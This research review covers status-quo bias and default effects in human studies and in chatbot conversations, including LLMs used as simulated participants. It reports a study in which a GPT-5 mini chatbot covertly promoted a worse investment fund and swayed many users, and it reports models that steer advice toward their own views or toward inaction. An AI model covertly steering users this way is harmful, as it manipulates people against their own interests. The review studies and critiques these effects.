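Yam and Feldman (2023), in *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #393*, describe an experiment that would vary the default and the status quo independently. They think Dinner and colleagues actually measured status quo bias. In their scenario, the builders have installed fluorescent bulbs, LED bulbs or neither. The answer form also comes in three versions, with fluorescent bulbs, LED bulbs or neither already selected, which makes nine groups in total.

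The neutral group has no installed bulbs and no preselected answer. Comparing it with a group that has only a preselected answer measures the effect of a default alone, and comparing it with a group that has only installed bulbs measures the effect of the status quo alone. In two of the groups, the installed bulb and the preselected answer conflict, so their choices would show which has more influence.

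The researchers added a neutral version of the story to the first draft of their plan after a reviewer's comment. They also replaced incandescent bulbs with LEDs because the United States was phasing out incandescent ones. Another reviewer worried that the comprehension questions would make the manipulation so obvious that participants might guess what the researchers expected.

The draft called for 1,500 American adults, or about 167 in each of nine groups. A comparison between two of these groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (Cohen's h) of about 0.31. Averaging over the other factor gives three groups of 500 and lowers the detectable effect size to about 0.18, which is small enough to cover most effects of practical interest.

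The project was a registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data. The editor, Chambers (2023), accepted the plan in June 2023 in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*. It was part of a master's thesis due that month, so Yam and Feldman probably collected the data soon afterwards. No results seem to have appeared since.

### How large default effects are outside a chat

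Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out version, where an option applied unless people declined it, with an opt-in version, where it applied only if they asked for it. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). For choices between two options, the researchers calculated d using the same kind of angle conversion as Cohen's h, so it is comparable to the h values from the chatbot experiments. In the 38 datasets with such choices, the average gap between the opt-out and opt-in versions was 27 percentage points.

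The average effect reported by Jachimowicz and colleagues compares people's choices when an option is the default with their choices when it is not. They left out comparisons with a forced choice, in which people must answer and neither option is preselected, so the average doesn't show how much a default shifts choices compared with a neutral question.

Comparing two opposite defaults can give a very different result from comparing one default with a neutral choice. In Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 experiment on organ donation, 82% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt out, 42% when they had to opt in, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Compared with the neutral version, the opt-out version raised agreement by only 3 points and the opt-in version lowered it by 37, so nearly all of the 40-point gap between the defaults came from the opt-in version.

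The 58 results also varied widely. Forty-six were positive and significant, two were negative and significant, and ten were not significant. The width of the interval around the average implies that effects have a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 across settings. A default in a new setting, such as a chat, could therefore plausibly have an effect anywhere from almost zero to well above 1.

Defaults had larger effects in consumer decisions and smaller ones in environmental decisions. They also had larger effects when people were likely to see them as advice or as the status quo. This suggests part of the average default effect is a status-quo effect, though the studies differed in many other ways.

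Published averages can be too high if researchers don't publish disappointing results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. Correcting for this raised the average to 0.80. But the method assumes that results scatter evenly around the average, which is doubtful when the true effects differ so much.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues of more than 200 studies of nudges. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04 after a correction that combines several models of publication bias. The corrected evidence was inconclusive for the category the meta-analysis calls "structure", which includes defaults and other changes to how a choice is arranged.

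| Analysis | Nudges included | Average effect | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults only | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Maier and colleagues, all estimates | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Maier and colleagues, all estimates | "Structure" | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise estimate from each study | "Structure" | – | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

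If people would otherwise split evenly, an effect of 0.68 means a gap of about 33 percentage points between the two defaults, and an effect of 0.12 means a gap of about 6.

The corrected figure for "structure" combines defaults with nudges that may have much smaller effects, so it does not estimate the effect of defaults alone. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also criticised the original meta-analysis in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, but they name defaults as one of a few exceptions to the claim in their title. A smaller meta-analysis from 2023, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, gives an average of 0.58 for 14 default effects, with a wide interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

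Newer replications are mixed. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the organ-donation experiment and a related one about health surveys with 1,920 people. They found the default effect again for organ donation but not for the surveys. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) argues that nudges in general may be much less effective than people thought. Defaults probably change choices in many settings, but a guess of 27 points for a new setting is more likely to be too high than too low.

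### Steering a choice during a chat

Before the status-quo experiments, Pilli built a chatbot that planned a trip over ten turns and repeatedly asked people to choose between two cities, hotels or restaurants. *Exploring Conversational Agents as an Effective Tool for Measuring Cognitive Biases* (Pilli, 2024) compared 100 people who saw persuasive descriptions with 100 who saw only facts. In one example, the persuasive version mentions the "spectacular natural views" of Brussels and the higher carbon emissions of the flight there, but for Malaga it gives only the area. The factual version gives the area of both cities.

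The two groups chose differently, with effect sizes of 0.109 for framing and 0.205 for loss aversion, on a scale that Pilli doesn't name. The factual version is a neutral condition, which few experiments on steering by chatbots have. But a city's views are more often a reason to visit than its area, so the persuasive version gave people more information as well as different wording. Neither city was a default or somewhere the person already planned to go.

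Pilli also found that the evidence for both biases became stronger as the conversation went on, and suggested that a longer chat measures them more reliably. That is probably right, but the stronger evidence doesn't mean people became more biased. Each extra choice adds data and reduces random noise, so the p-value would tend to fall even if the bias stayed the same.

A chatbot can also try to move people away from an answer they have already given. In *Chatbots as decision aids*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) asked 48 people 20 questions about surviving in the wilderness. Half thought they were chatting with a bot called COCCO, and the other half with a researcher called Hugo. A person sent the messages in both cases. On some questions the assistant contradicted the participant's answer, whatever it was, and let them change it.

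| After the assistant contradicted an answer | Changed it for the "chatbot" | Changed it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 50% of 86 | 13% of 94 |
| Assistant volunteered a hint | 73% of 106 | 47% of 100 |
| All cases, including hints people asked for | 64% of 204 | 31% of 200 |

The first row is the most striking, since half the answers changed after a supposed chatbot disagreed without giving a reason. People had held these answers for only a few seconds and knew little about the subject, so they had much less reason to keep them than someone has to keep a real job or pension. The experiment also had no group that could reconsider without being contradicted, so some answers might have changed without the disagreement.

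The comparison between chatbot and human is confounded because COCCO replied in about 2 seconds and Hugo in about 12, and Hugo also had a photograph and more varied phrasing. The 404 contradictions came from only 48 people, so the percentages are less certain than if each contradiction had come from a different person.

### A chatbot that promotes one of two funds

A much larger experiment measured what a chatbot can do when it openly argues for an option. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. Participants first decided how much to invest each time, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests x units each time, the payout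 is the same multiple of

- (x − 2) × 0.91 in the first fund
- (x − 6) × 0.97 in the second fund

For an investment of x = 45 units, the first fund comes to 39.1 and the second to 37.8, so the first is better. At x = 100 the second is better, at 91.2 against 89.2, and the two are equal at about 66.7 units. Movements of the index affect both funds equally, so each participant had one right answer whatever their attitude to risk, unlike in the job and budget questions, which have no right answer.

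Some participants chose without advice. Others had to send one to ten messages to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed it to promote one of the funds, picked at random, without telling participants. They gave the chatbot the fees and the amount invested but no particular arguments. In a third version, the chatbot supposedly came from the participant's bank. In a fourth, the advisers were ordinary participants who earned a commission if the investor picked the fund they were promoting.

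Without advice, 63.7% of 300 people chose the better fund. About 300 people were in each of the other groups:

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 53 points |
| Chatbot from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 55 points |
| Human on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31 points |

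Compared with no advice, the ordinary chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund and lowered that share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

The 53-point gap is the most reliable of these results, because the fund the chatbot promoted was chosen at random. Greubel and colleagues ran the no-advice version and the chatbot versions on different days, and the groups differed in some characteristics. Adjusting for those differences changes the two shifts only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points.

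Participants had little to lose by following bad advice. Given the average growth of the index, picking the worse fund cost someone who invested 100 units about 6 pence, and someone who invested 45 units about 4 pence. Participants didn't know these amounts, but they knew their whole payment would be a few pounds. Someone investing a pension might check the fees more carefully.

Telling people about the bank's interest made no measurable difference. Participants knew that another participant, playing the bank, received a bonus that depended on their choice, but they didn't know which fund triggered it. They therefore had reason to distrust the advice but couldn't tell in which direction to correct for it. Greubel and colleagues also review research on shopping, including a study by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often,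 and disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce this.

The proposed test of whether status-quo wording works as a hint assumes that customers discount hints from a company that profits if they stay. Participants here didn't discount even open advice after a vague warning, so customers may not discount a subtler hint either.

The chatbot also outperformed the human advisers in both directions. In a smaller follow-up, participants who worked as financial advisers narrowed but didn't close the gap. The chatbot and the humans used similar arguments and gave clear recommendations about equally often. Greubel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot argued more persuasively, based partly on ratings of the conversations. But the ratings came from GPT-5 mini, which also wrote the chatbot's messages and may rate its own style more highly.

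### Why promoting a fund is not status-quo framing

Neither fund was the participant's current one. The promoted fund wasn't a default either, because participants had to pick a fund themselves. The chatbot also gave reasons, answered questions and could do the arithmetic for the participant, rather than only labelling an option.

The "Neutral" in "Chatbot Neutral", the name of the ordinary chatbot treatment, means that the chatbot didn't belong to a bank. The chatbot still promoted a fund, so this treatment is not neutral presentation. The baseline is people who had no chatbot.

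When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. An impartial chatbot would therefore probably have helped people too, so some or even all of the headline 23.6-point gain could come from help with a difficult calculation rather than from promotion. The headline 29.3-point loss from promoting the worse fund would probably be larger if measured against an impartial chatbot.

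Despite these limits, the experiment gives a sense of scale. The 53-point gap compares the same fund when the chatbot promotes it and when the chatbot promotes the other fund, so the comparable figure is the full status-quo effect. That effect averaged 18 points over three questions in Pilli and Nallur's corrected 2026 figures for the simple conversation, about a third of the gap.

Under Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule, status-quo wording shifts 17% of people to the status-quo option. By the same calculation, the chatbot shifted 65% of those who would have chosen the worse fund and 46% of those who would have chosen the better one. These are net figures, since a few people may have moved the other way. The gap suggests that the chatbot's arguments worked better when they were correct. A choice between two colleges has no equivalent of this effect.

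These results don't establish that persuasion is generally three times as powerful as status-quo framing. The fund choice was a calculation that many people found hard, and they had good reason to trust a computer with it. They might be less willing to let a chatbot persuade them to take a teaching job. A fair comparison would offer the same options to people from the same pool. One group would read the words "your current fund", another would read an argument for that fund, and a third would read a neutral list. A fourth group could receive both the wording and the argument, as customers of a real pension company might.

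### Testing a default in a chat

None of these chat experiments isolates the effect of a default. Pilli's travellers and Greubel and colleagues' investors had to pick an option themselves, and Amiot and colleagues' participants had to answer before the assistant tried to change their minds. The meta-analyses can't predict what a default would do in a chat either, because their averages compare two defaults with each other and the effects vary too much between settings.

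A test could adapt Yam and Feldman's nine groups. In the story, the customer would either already have one of two pension funds or be new and have neither. The chatbot would then either list the funds and ask the customer to choose, or say that it will use one of them unless the customer objects. Because the second approach sounds like a recommendation, another version could avoid this by explaining that a computer chose the default at random.

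The number of people such an experiment needs depends on how large a shift it is meant to detect. Suppose people would split evenly without a default, and a default adds half of the 27 points found in the meta-analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment needs about 210 people who see the default and 210 who see a neutral list. If the true difference is only 5 points, it needs nearly 1,600 in each group.

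The researchers would also have to let people say nothing. If the chatbot keeps asking until it gets a reply, as GPT-4o mini did in Pilli and Nallur's experiments, nobody can accept the default by doing nothing. But silence is hard to interpret in an online study, because a participant who stops typing may have accepted the bond fund, lost their connection or stepped away. One solution is to give participants a fixed time to object, then move them on to an unrelated task. Those who complete the task have stayed in the study, so the researchers can count their silence as a choice.

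## Tests of language models as simulated users and as presenters of choices

Several of the experiments proposed so far would need hundreds or thousands of participants. If a language model could answer as those people would, researchers could compare wordings in an afternoon. Pilli and Nallur tried this with the 1,100 people in their 2026 sample, creating a simulated user for each by telling a language model to answer as that person would.

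The model read the person's age, sex, ethnicity, nationality, country of residence and employment status. It then read the transcript of their conversation with the chatbot, followed by the version of the question they had seen, and chose an option. Pilli and Nallur wrote three levels of instruction:

- **Level 1** told the model only that it was a participant in a research study.
- **Level 2** told it that it was a human participant and should answer as naturally as in everyday life.
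- **Level 3** told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, including status quo bias, and to avoid overthinking.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a smaller "mini" version of each. Pilli and Nallur's January paper adds three open models: gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 and Qwen3. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model return its most likely answer instead of sampling from several.

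### Guessing what each person chose

GPT-4.1 did best, getting the choices of 753 of 1,100 people right at level 2, a score of 0.685. GPT-5 scored between 0.53 and 0.62, and GPT-5-mini scored only 0.46 at level 1, which is worse than tossing a coin. Pilli and Nallur call this score precision, but the results in their appendix show that it is the share of people whose choice the model got right.

They describe this as significantly better than chance. But most people agreed on the budget and the investments, so chance is easy to beat. Someone who guessed the even budget split, the moderate-risk company and College A for everyone, whatever the wording, would have been right 754 times. This figure and the other recalculations below use the corrected human counts. All three options were the favourites in the neutral groups of the original 1988 study, so anyone who had read it could have made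 these guesses.

GPT-4.1 mostly did something similar. In 14 of the 18 groups, it chose the same option for everyone in the group. In the other four, its guesses varied, and it was right for 131 of 266 people (49%).

When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, the score fell only slightly, because the model had been getting little or no information from the replies. They conclude similarly that the model could predict what people tend to do but not what a particular person would do.

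The January paper gives a more optimistic account of the value of a transcript. For the investment question, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted people's choices 28% of the time when it saw only the question, 62% when it also had the person's details and the level 1 instruction, and 76% when it had the transcript as well. Pilli and Nallur take this as evidence that conversation helps a model predict individual choices. But 76% is also the share of people who chose the moderate-risk company, and with the transcript GPT-4.1 chose that company for practically everyone. Without any of the extra material, it mostly chose the high-risk company, which has the higher expected return.

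The same thing happened in their question about driving or taking public transport. In one group of 44 people, 38 had chosen to drive. GPT-4.1 chose public transport for everyone when it saw only the question, and driving for everyone when it had the transcripts, so its accuracy rose from 14% to 86%. This gain doesn't show that the model learned anything about the individuals, because the transcripts changed its answer for the whole group.

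### An effect six times too large

A model that predicts individuals poorly could still be useful if it got the overall effect of a wording right. For the job question, the published effect size for GPT-4.1 is h = 2.78 at levels 1 and 2, compared with 0.46 for people.

The appendix shows that Pilli and Nallur correctly calculated this number by comparing College A's share when it is the current job with its share when College B is. Comparing the two staying rates would instead give a huge score to a model that always picked College A and zero to one that always stayed. At level 2, GPT-4.1 chose College A for all 70 people who worked there and for none of the 51 who worked at College B. With the usual small correction for shares of exactly 0% and 100%, which adds half a person to each count, these results give the printed value of 2.777.

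In the job question, the model always chose to stay. In the investment question, it chose the moderate-risk company for all 112 people who had inherited either that company or the high-risk one, which gives an h of 0.007. The people themselves showed no effect either, but about a quarter of them chose the high-risk company, which the model never did.

The appendix also makes it possible to work out how much the simulated users' choices changed from neutral presentation. The table shows GPT-4.1 at level 2, after the simple conversation:

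| Option | People: neutral to status quo | GPT-4.1: neutral to status quo | Change for people, in points | Change for GPT-4.1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 budget | 23% to 49% | 0% to 29% | +26 | +29 |
| 50/50 budget | 77% to 86% | 100% to 100% | +10 | 0 |
| College A | 55% to 70% | 88% to 100% | +15 | +12 |
| College B | 45% to 53% | 12% to 100% | +8 | +88 |
| Moderate-risk company | 73% to 74% | 100% to 100% | +2 | 0 |
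| High-risk company | 27% to 22% | 0% to 0% | −5 | 0 |

The gains for the 60/40 budget and College A are close to the human ones, but the gain for College B is more than ten times the human gain. A researcher would need the human results to know which rows to trust.

Pilli and Nallur nevertheless report that GPT-4.1 reproduced the bias with a precision of 1.00 at levels 1 and 2. This second kind of precision measures only whether an effect was significant, so an h of 2.78 counts as a match for 0.46. It is also calculated from only six comparisons (three questions after each of two kinds of conversation). GPT-5 scored 0 at level 1 and 0.5 at level 2, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better simulator.

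The January paper scores the models on twelve comparisons, including those on other kinds of framing. GPT-4.1 matched the human result in nine at levels 1 and 2, and the open models matched it in five to eight, depending on the model and the level. Always predicting a significant effect would have matched the human result in six.

The simulation also gave misleading results about mental load. At level 2, GPT-4.1's effect for the budget fell from 0.99 after the simple conversation to 0.60 after the demanding one, while the human effect stayed at about 0.8.

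At level 3, GPT-4.1 showed a very large effect for every question, including the investments (h = 2.77). In the neutral group, it chose the 60/40 budget for 56 of the 60 people, though only 14 of them had chosen it themselves. Pilli and Nallur find that level 3 came closest to matching how the effect changed with load in people. But two of the three effects were already near their maximum after the simple conversation, so they had little room to grow.

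### Why the simulation exaggerates

The temperature setting may partly explain these extreme effects. If a model gives College A a 60% probability, it will answer "College A" every time at temperature zero, so a slight preference will look unanimous. Researchers might find less extreme effects if they sampled many answers per person or read the probabilities directly.

The models may also have learned the expected result. Pilli and Nallur think contamination is unlikely, because the models' training data ended in September 2024 and the experiment took place in 2025. The models therefore can't have seen these participants' answers, but they could have seen the 1988 questions and findings, and the researchers accept that the models may only be matching patterns from their training data.

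*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Qwen on choices between options in different currencies. Both models strongly preferred the currency that people preferred, whatever the value of the safe option. A model can't spend either currency, so a natural explanation is that the models copied the human preference, which the paper calls mimicry.

Pilli and Nallur suggest that simulated users could become a scalable tool for A/B testing, in which a company compares two versions of a message on its users, though they add that more research is needed first. Their own data are evidence against using simulated users to test status-quo framing. A company that wants to test the words "your current fund" needs to know how much they would change users' choices, and the simulation got the size of that change wrong. Models may still help with preparation. For example, a researcher could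 ask one what "decrease auto program by 10%" means and find the ambiguity before recruiting anyone.

### Do models prefer to leave things alone?

A chatbot that helps with a decision has to describe the options and often give advice. If its model leans towards the status quo, that could affect both the descriptions and the advice.

In an early test of simulated economic agents, John Horton (2023) gave a model status-quo choices and questions about fairness and hiring, each as a single prompt without a conversation. Pilli and Nallur similarly gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini only the question, with no person to imitate, and both models still made biased choices.

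Most of the newer evidence is about omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. Doing nothing usually means keeping the status quo.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. They asked the models either to advise people or to answer as people would. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than the participants did. A second, preregistered study with 490 people gave the same result. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" even when rephrasing made "no" stand for the opposite action, a bias that people did not show. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the patterns held across different models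 and ways of prompting.

If this habit carries over to ordinary advice, the user's phrasing could change the recommendation. A model that leans towards "no" would favour staying if asked "Should I leave College A?" and leaving if asked "Should I stay at College A?", even though the decision is the same.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver should give it. In the second, the friend is about to go ahead, and the question is whether to stop them. Anyone with a consistent view on whether the deer should die will answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one version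 and die in the other, so its answers can't come from a view about the deer.

| Model | "No" both times (omission bias) | "Yes" both times (action bias) | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
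| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the table is a poor guide to how the best current assistants behave. GPT-4o mini also delivered the conversations in Pilli and Nallur's human experiments, but it followed a script that left little room for its own biases to influence participants.

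Cheung and colleagues' second study helps to expose a weakness in the test. In the deer example, "no" means inaction in both versions, and the test scores every pair the same way. A model that tends to answer "no" would therefore get a high score for omission bias, whether or not it favored inaction.

The rates also depend on how Lee and colleagues picked the scenarios. They had a language model answer each one from five philosophical perspectives and kept those where the perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30% on the 218 scenarios they kept, 17% on a random selection from all 657, and 12% on a selection from the rejected ones. The two versions of a scenario also aren't perfectly equivalent. A friend who is already about to act has presumably judged the act to be right, which gives the driver some reason not to interfere. A reader might take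 the same kind of hint from a commission's current budget.

Results like these can also depend on formatting. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". A test of whether a model favours the current job would have to vary the labels and order of the options, or it might measure their effects instead.

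A chatbot can also create a status quo by recommending something early in a conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick with its first answer when it could see that answer. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model, with the model changing its mind 33% of the time if it could see the earlier answer and 31% if it couldn't. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students likewise held on more firmly to a product launch when they had made the decision themselves. A chatbot that has suggested a bond fund may therefore defend it later, and the customer would have trouble telling this from a fresh assessment.

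### From a model's preference to its wording

A model with a preference doesn't necessarily pass it on. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. The researchers first made each model pick a side. When they asked for the best case for either side, all six models argued both sides about equally well, with almost no trace of their own position. When a user who leaned one way asked for advice on the same questions, all six shifted towards their own position, though by very different amounts. On public policy, some models went along with the user almost completely, some pressed their own view and some avoided taking a side.

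This suggests that checking whether a chatbot can write a balanced list is not enough, because the same model may be even-handed when asked for arguments and lean one way when a user asks what to do. But the study doesn't show whether the models lean towards keeping things as they are, because its questions had no current option.

All of these tests score which option a model picks or how far its advice leans. An audit of status-quo framing would have to look at the sentences themselves. Auditors could write several hundred requests in which a user mentions a current job, pension fund or phone plan, and a matching set in which the user has just received both offers. They would then count how often the assistant

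- labels an option with a word such as "keep", "stay" or "switch"
- puts the current option first
- mentions the costs of changing but not the costs of staying
- recommends the current option.

As in the human experiments, they would need to swap which option is current. They should also leave the first item out of any score for bias, because a user who writes "should I stay?" will naturally get an answer that uses the word "stay".

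### The user's current job is a relevant fact

Developers publish rules on how their models should influence people. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, and counted selective emphasis as a form of steering. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out both exploiting psychological weaknesses to influence people and deliberately creating false impressions through selective framing.

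Rules of this kind are easiest to apply to a chatbot that promotes a fund for its operator's benefit. They are harder to apply to a phrase such as "Remain at College A", which may shift the user's choice even though it is true, need not serve any agenda, and may repeat words the user has just used. Pilli and Nallur argue that any way of presenting options influences the person choosing, even if nobody has thought about it.

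A chatbot also can't solve the problem by leaving out the current job. Neutral presentation worked in the experiments because the participant was a new graduate with two offers. If a professor already works at College A, a list that treats both jobs as new offers would be inaccurate. It would also hide facts that matter to the decision, such as the cost of moving house, the years already served towards tenure and how much more the professor knows about one college than the other. A professor who overlooked these because the list looked balanced would have reason to complain.

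However, a chatbot can tell users about their current situation without using status-quo wording to describe the options. It could write "You work at College A now, and moving would mean selling your house", and then describe "College A" and "College B" in the same way, without "remain" or "move".

An experiment could test whether this makes a difference. Everyone would read the same story, in which they already work at one of the colleges, but half would see the plain labels and half would see "remain" and "move". Any difference between the halves would then come from the labels. The labels probably account for only part of the status-quo effect, so the groups would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of h = 0.20 between two groups requires about 392 people in each.

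Pilli and Nallur propose a more ambitious remedy, a chatbot that detects when a user is especially prone to bias and then presents the options more clearly. They also warn that a company could use the same ability to exploit users, since a model could infer their susceptibility from the conversation and a few personal details. Their results give little support to either possibility. Random replies worked almost as well as real ones, and removing the personal details didn't change the accuracy of GPT-4.1's group results at levels 1 and 2. The experiments didn't test a system with months of a user's real conversations, which might do better.

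### Describing the choice from both starting points

Another possible remedy is based on the reversal test. After describing the move from College A to College B, the chatbot would ask the professor to imagine already working at College B and considering a move to College A. A professor who would stay in both cases could then consider why.

Lee and colleagues tried a version of this on models, as one of four ways to reduce omission bias:

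| Instruction to the model | Average omission bias |
|---|---|
| Reason step by step before answering | Fell |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | Fell |
| Give a tentative answer, argue against it, then answer again | Rose |
| Imagine the version with the opposite default, then answer | Rose |

Imagining the opposite default made things worse on average. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that leans towards inaction early may use the extra reasoning to justify inaction, whereas one that starts from a principle forms a view about the outcome first. This explanation would fit the second and third rows well, but it fits the fourth less obviously because that instruction didn't require an early answer.

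The two instructions that helped made answers more consistent on average, but they also increased the share of scenarios in which the model chose to act both times. A user with a job offer would then get unwarranted advice to leave in some cases where the model would otherwise have given unwarranted advice to stay.

These results concern a model's own answers to moral dilemmas and don't predict how a professor would react to the same exercise. The models also had to imagine the other version, while a chatbot could write it out in full for the user. A human test would need both status-quo groups, with half the people in each reading the choice from one side and half from both. If the exercise works, the shares who stay with the status quo in the two groups should add up to closer to 100% among people who read both sides than among those who read one.

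A chatbot can also check its own advice this way, without involving the user. The system would ask the model the question twice in separate conversations, once with the user at College A and once at College B, and compare the recommendations. Advice to stay in both cases would suggest bias but not prove it. The professor's house and colleagues really are near College A, so the check is informative only if the second version gives the imaginary professor equally strong ties to College B.
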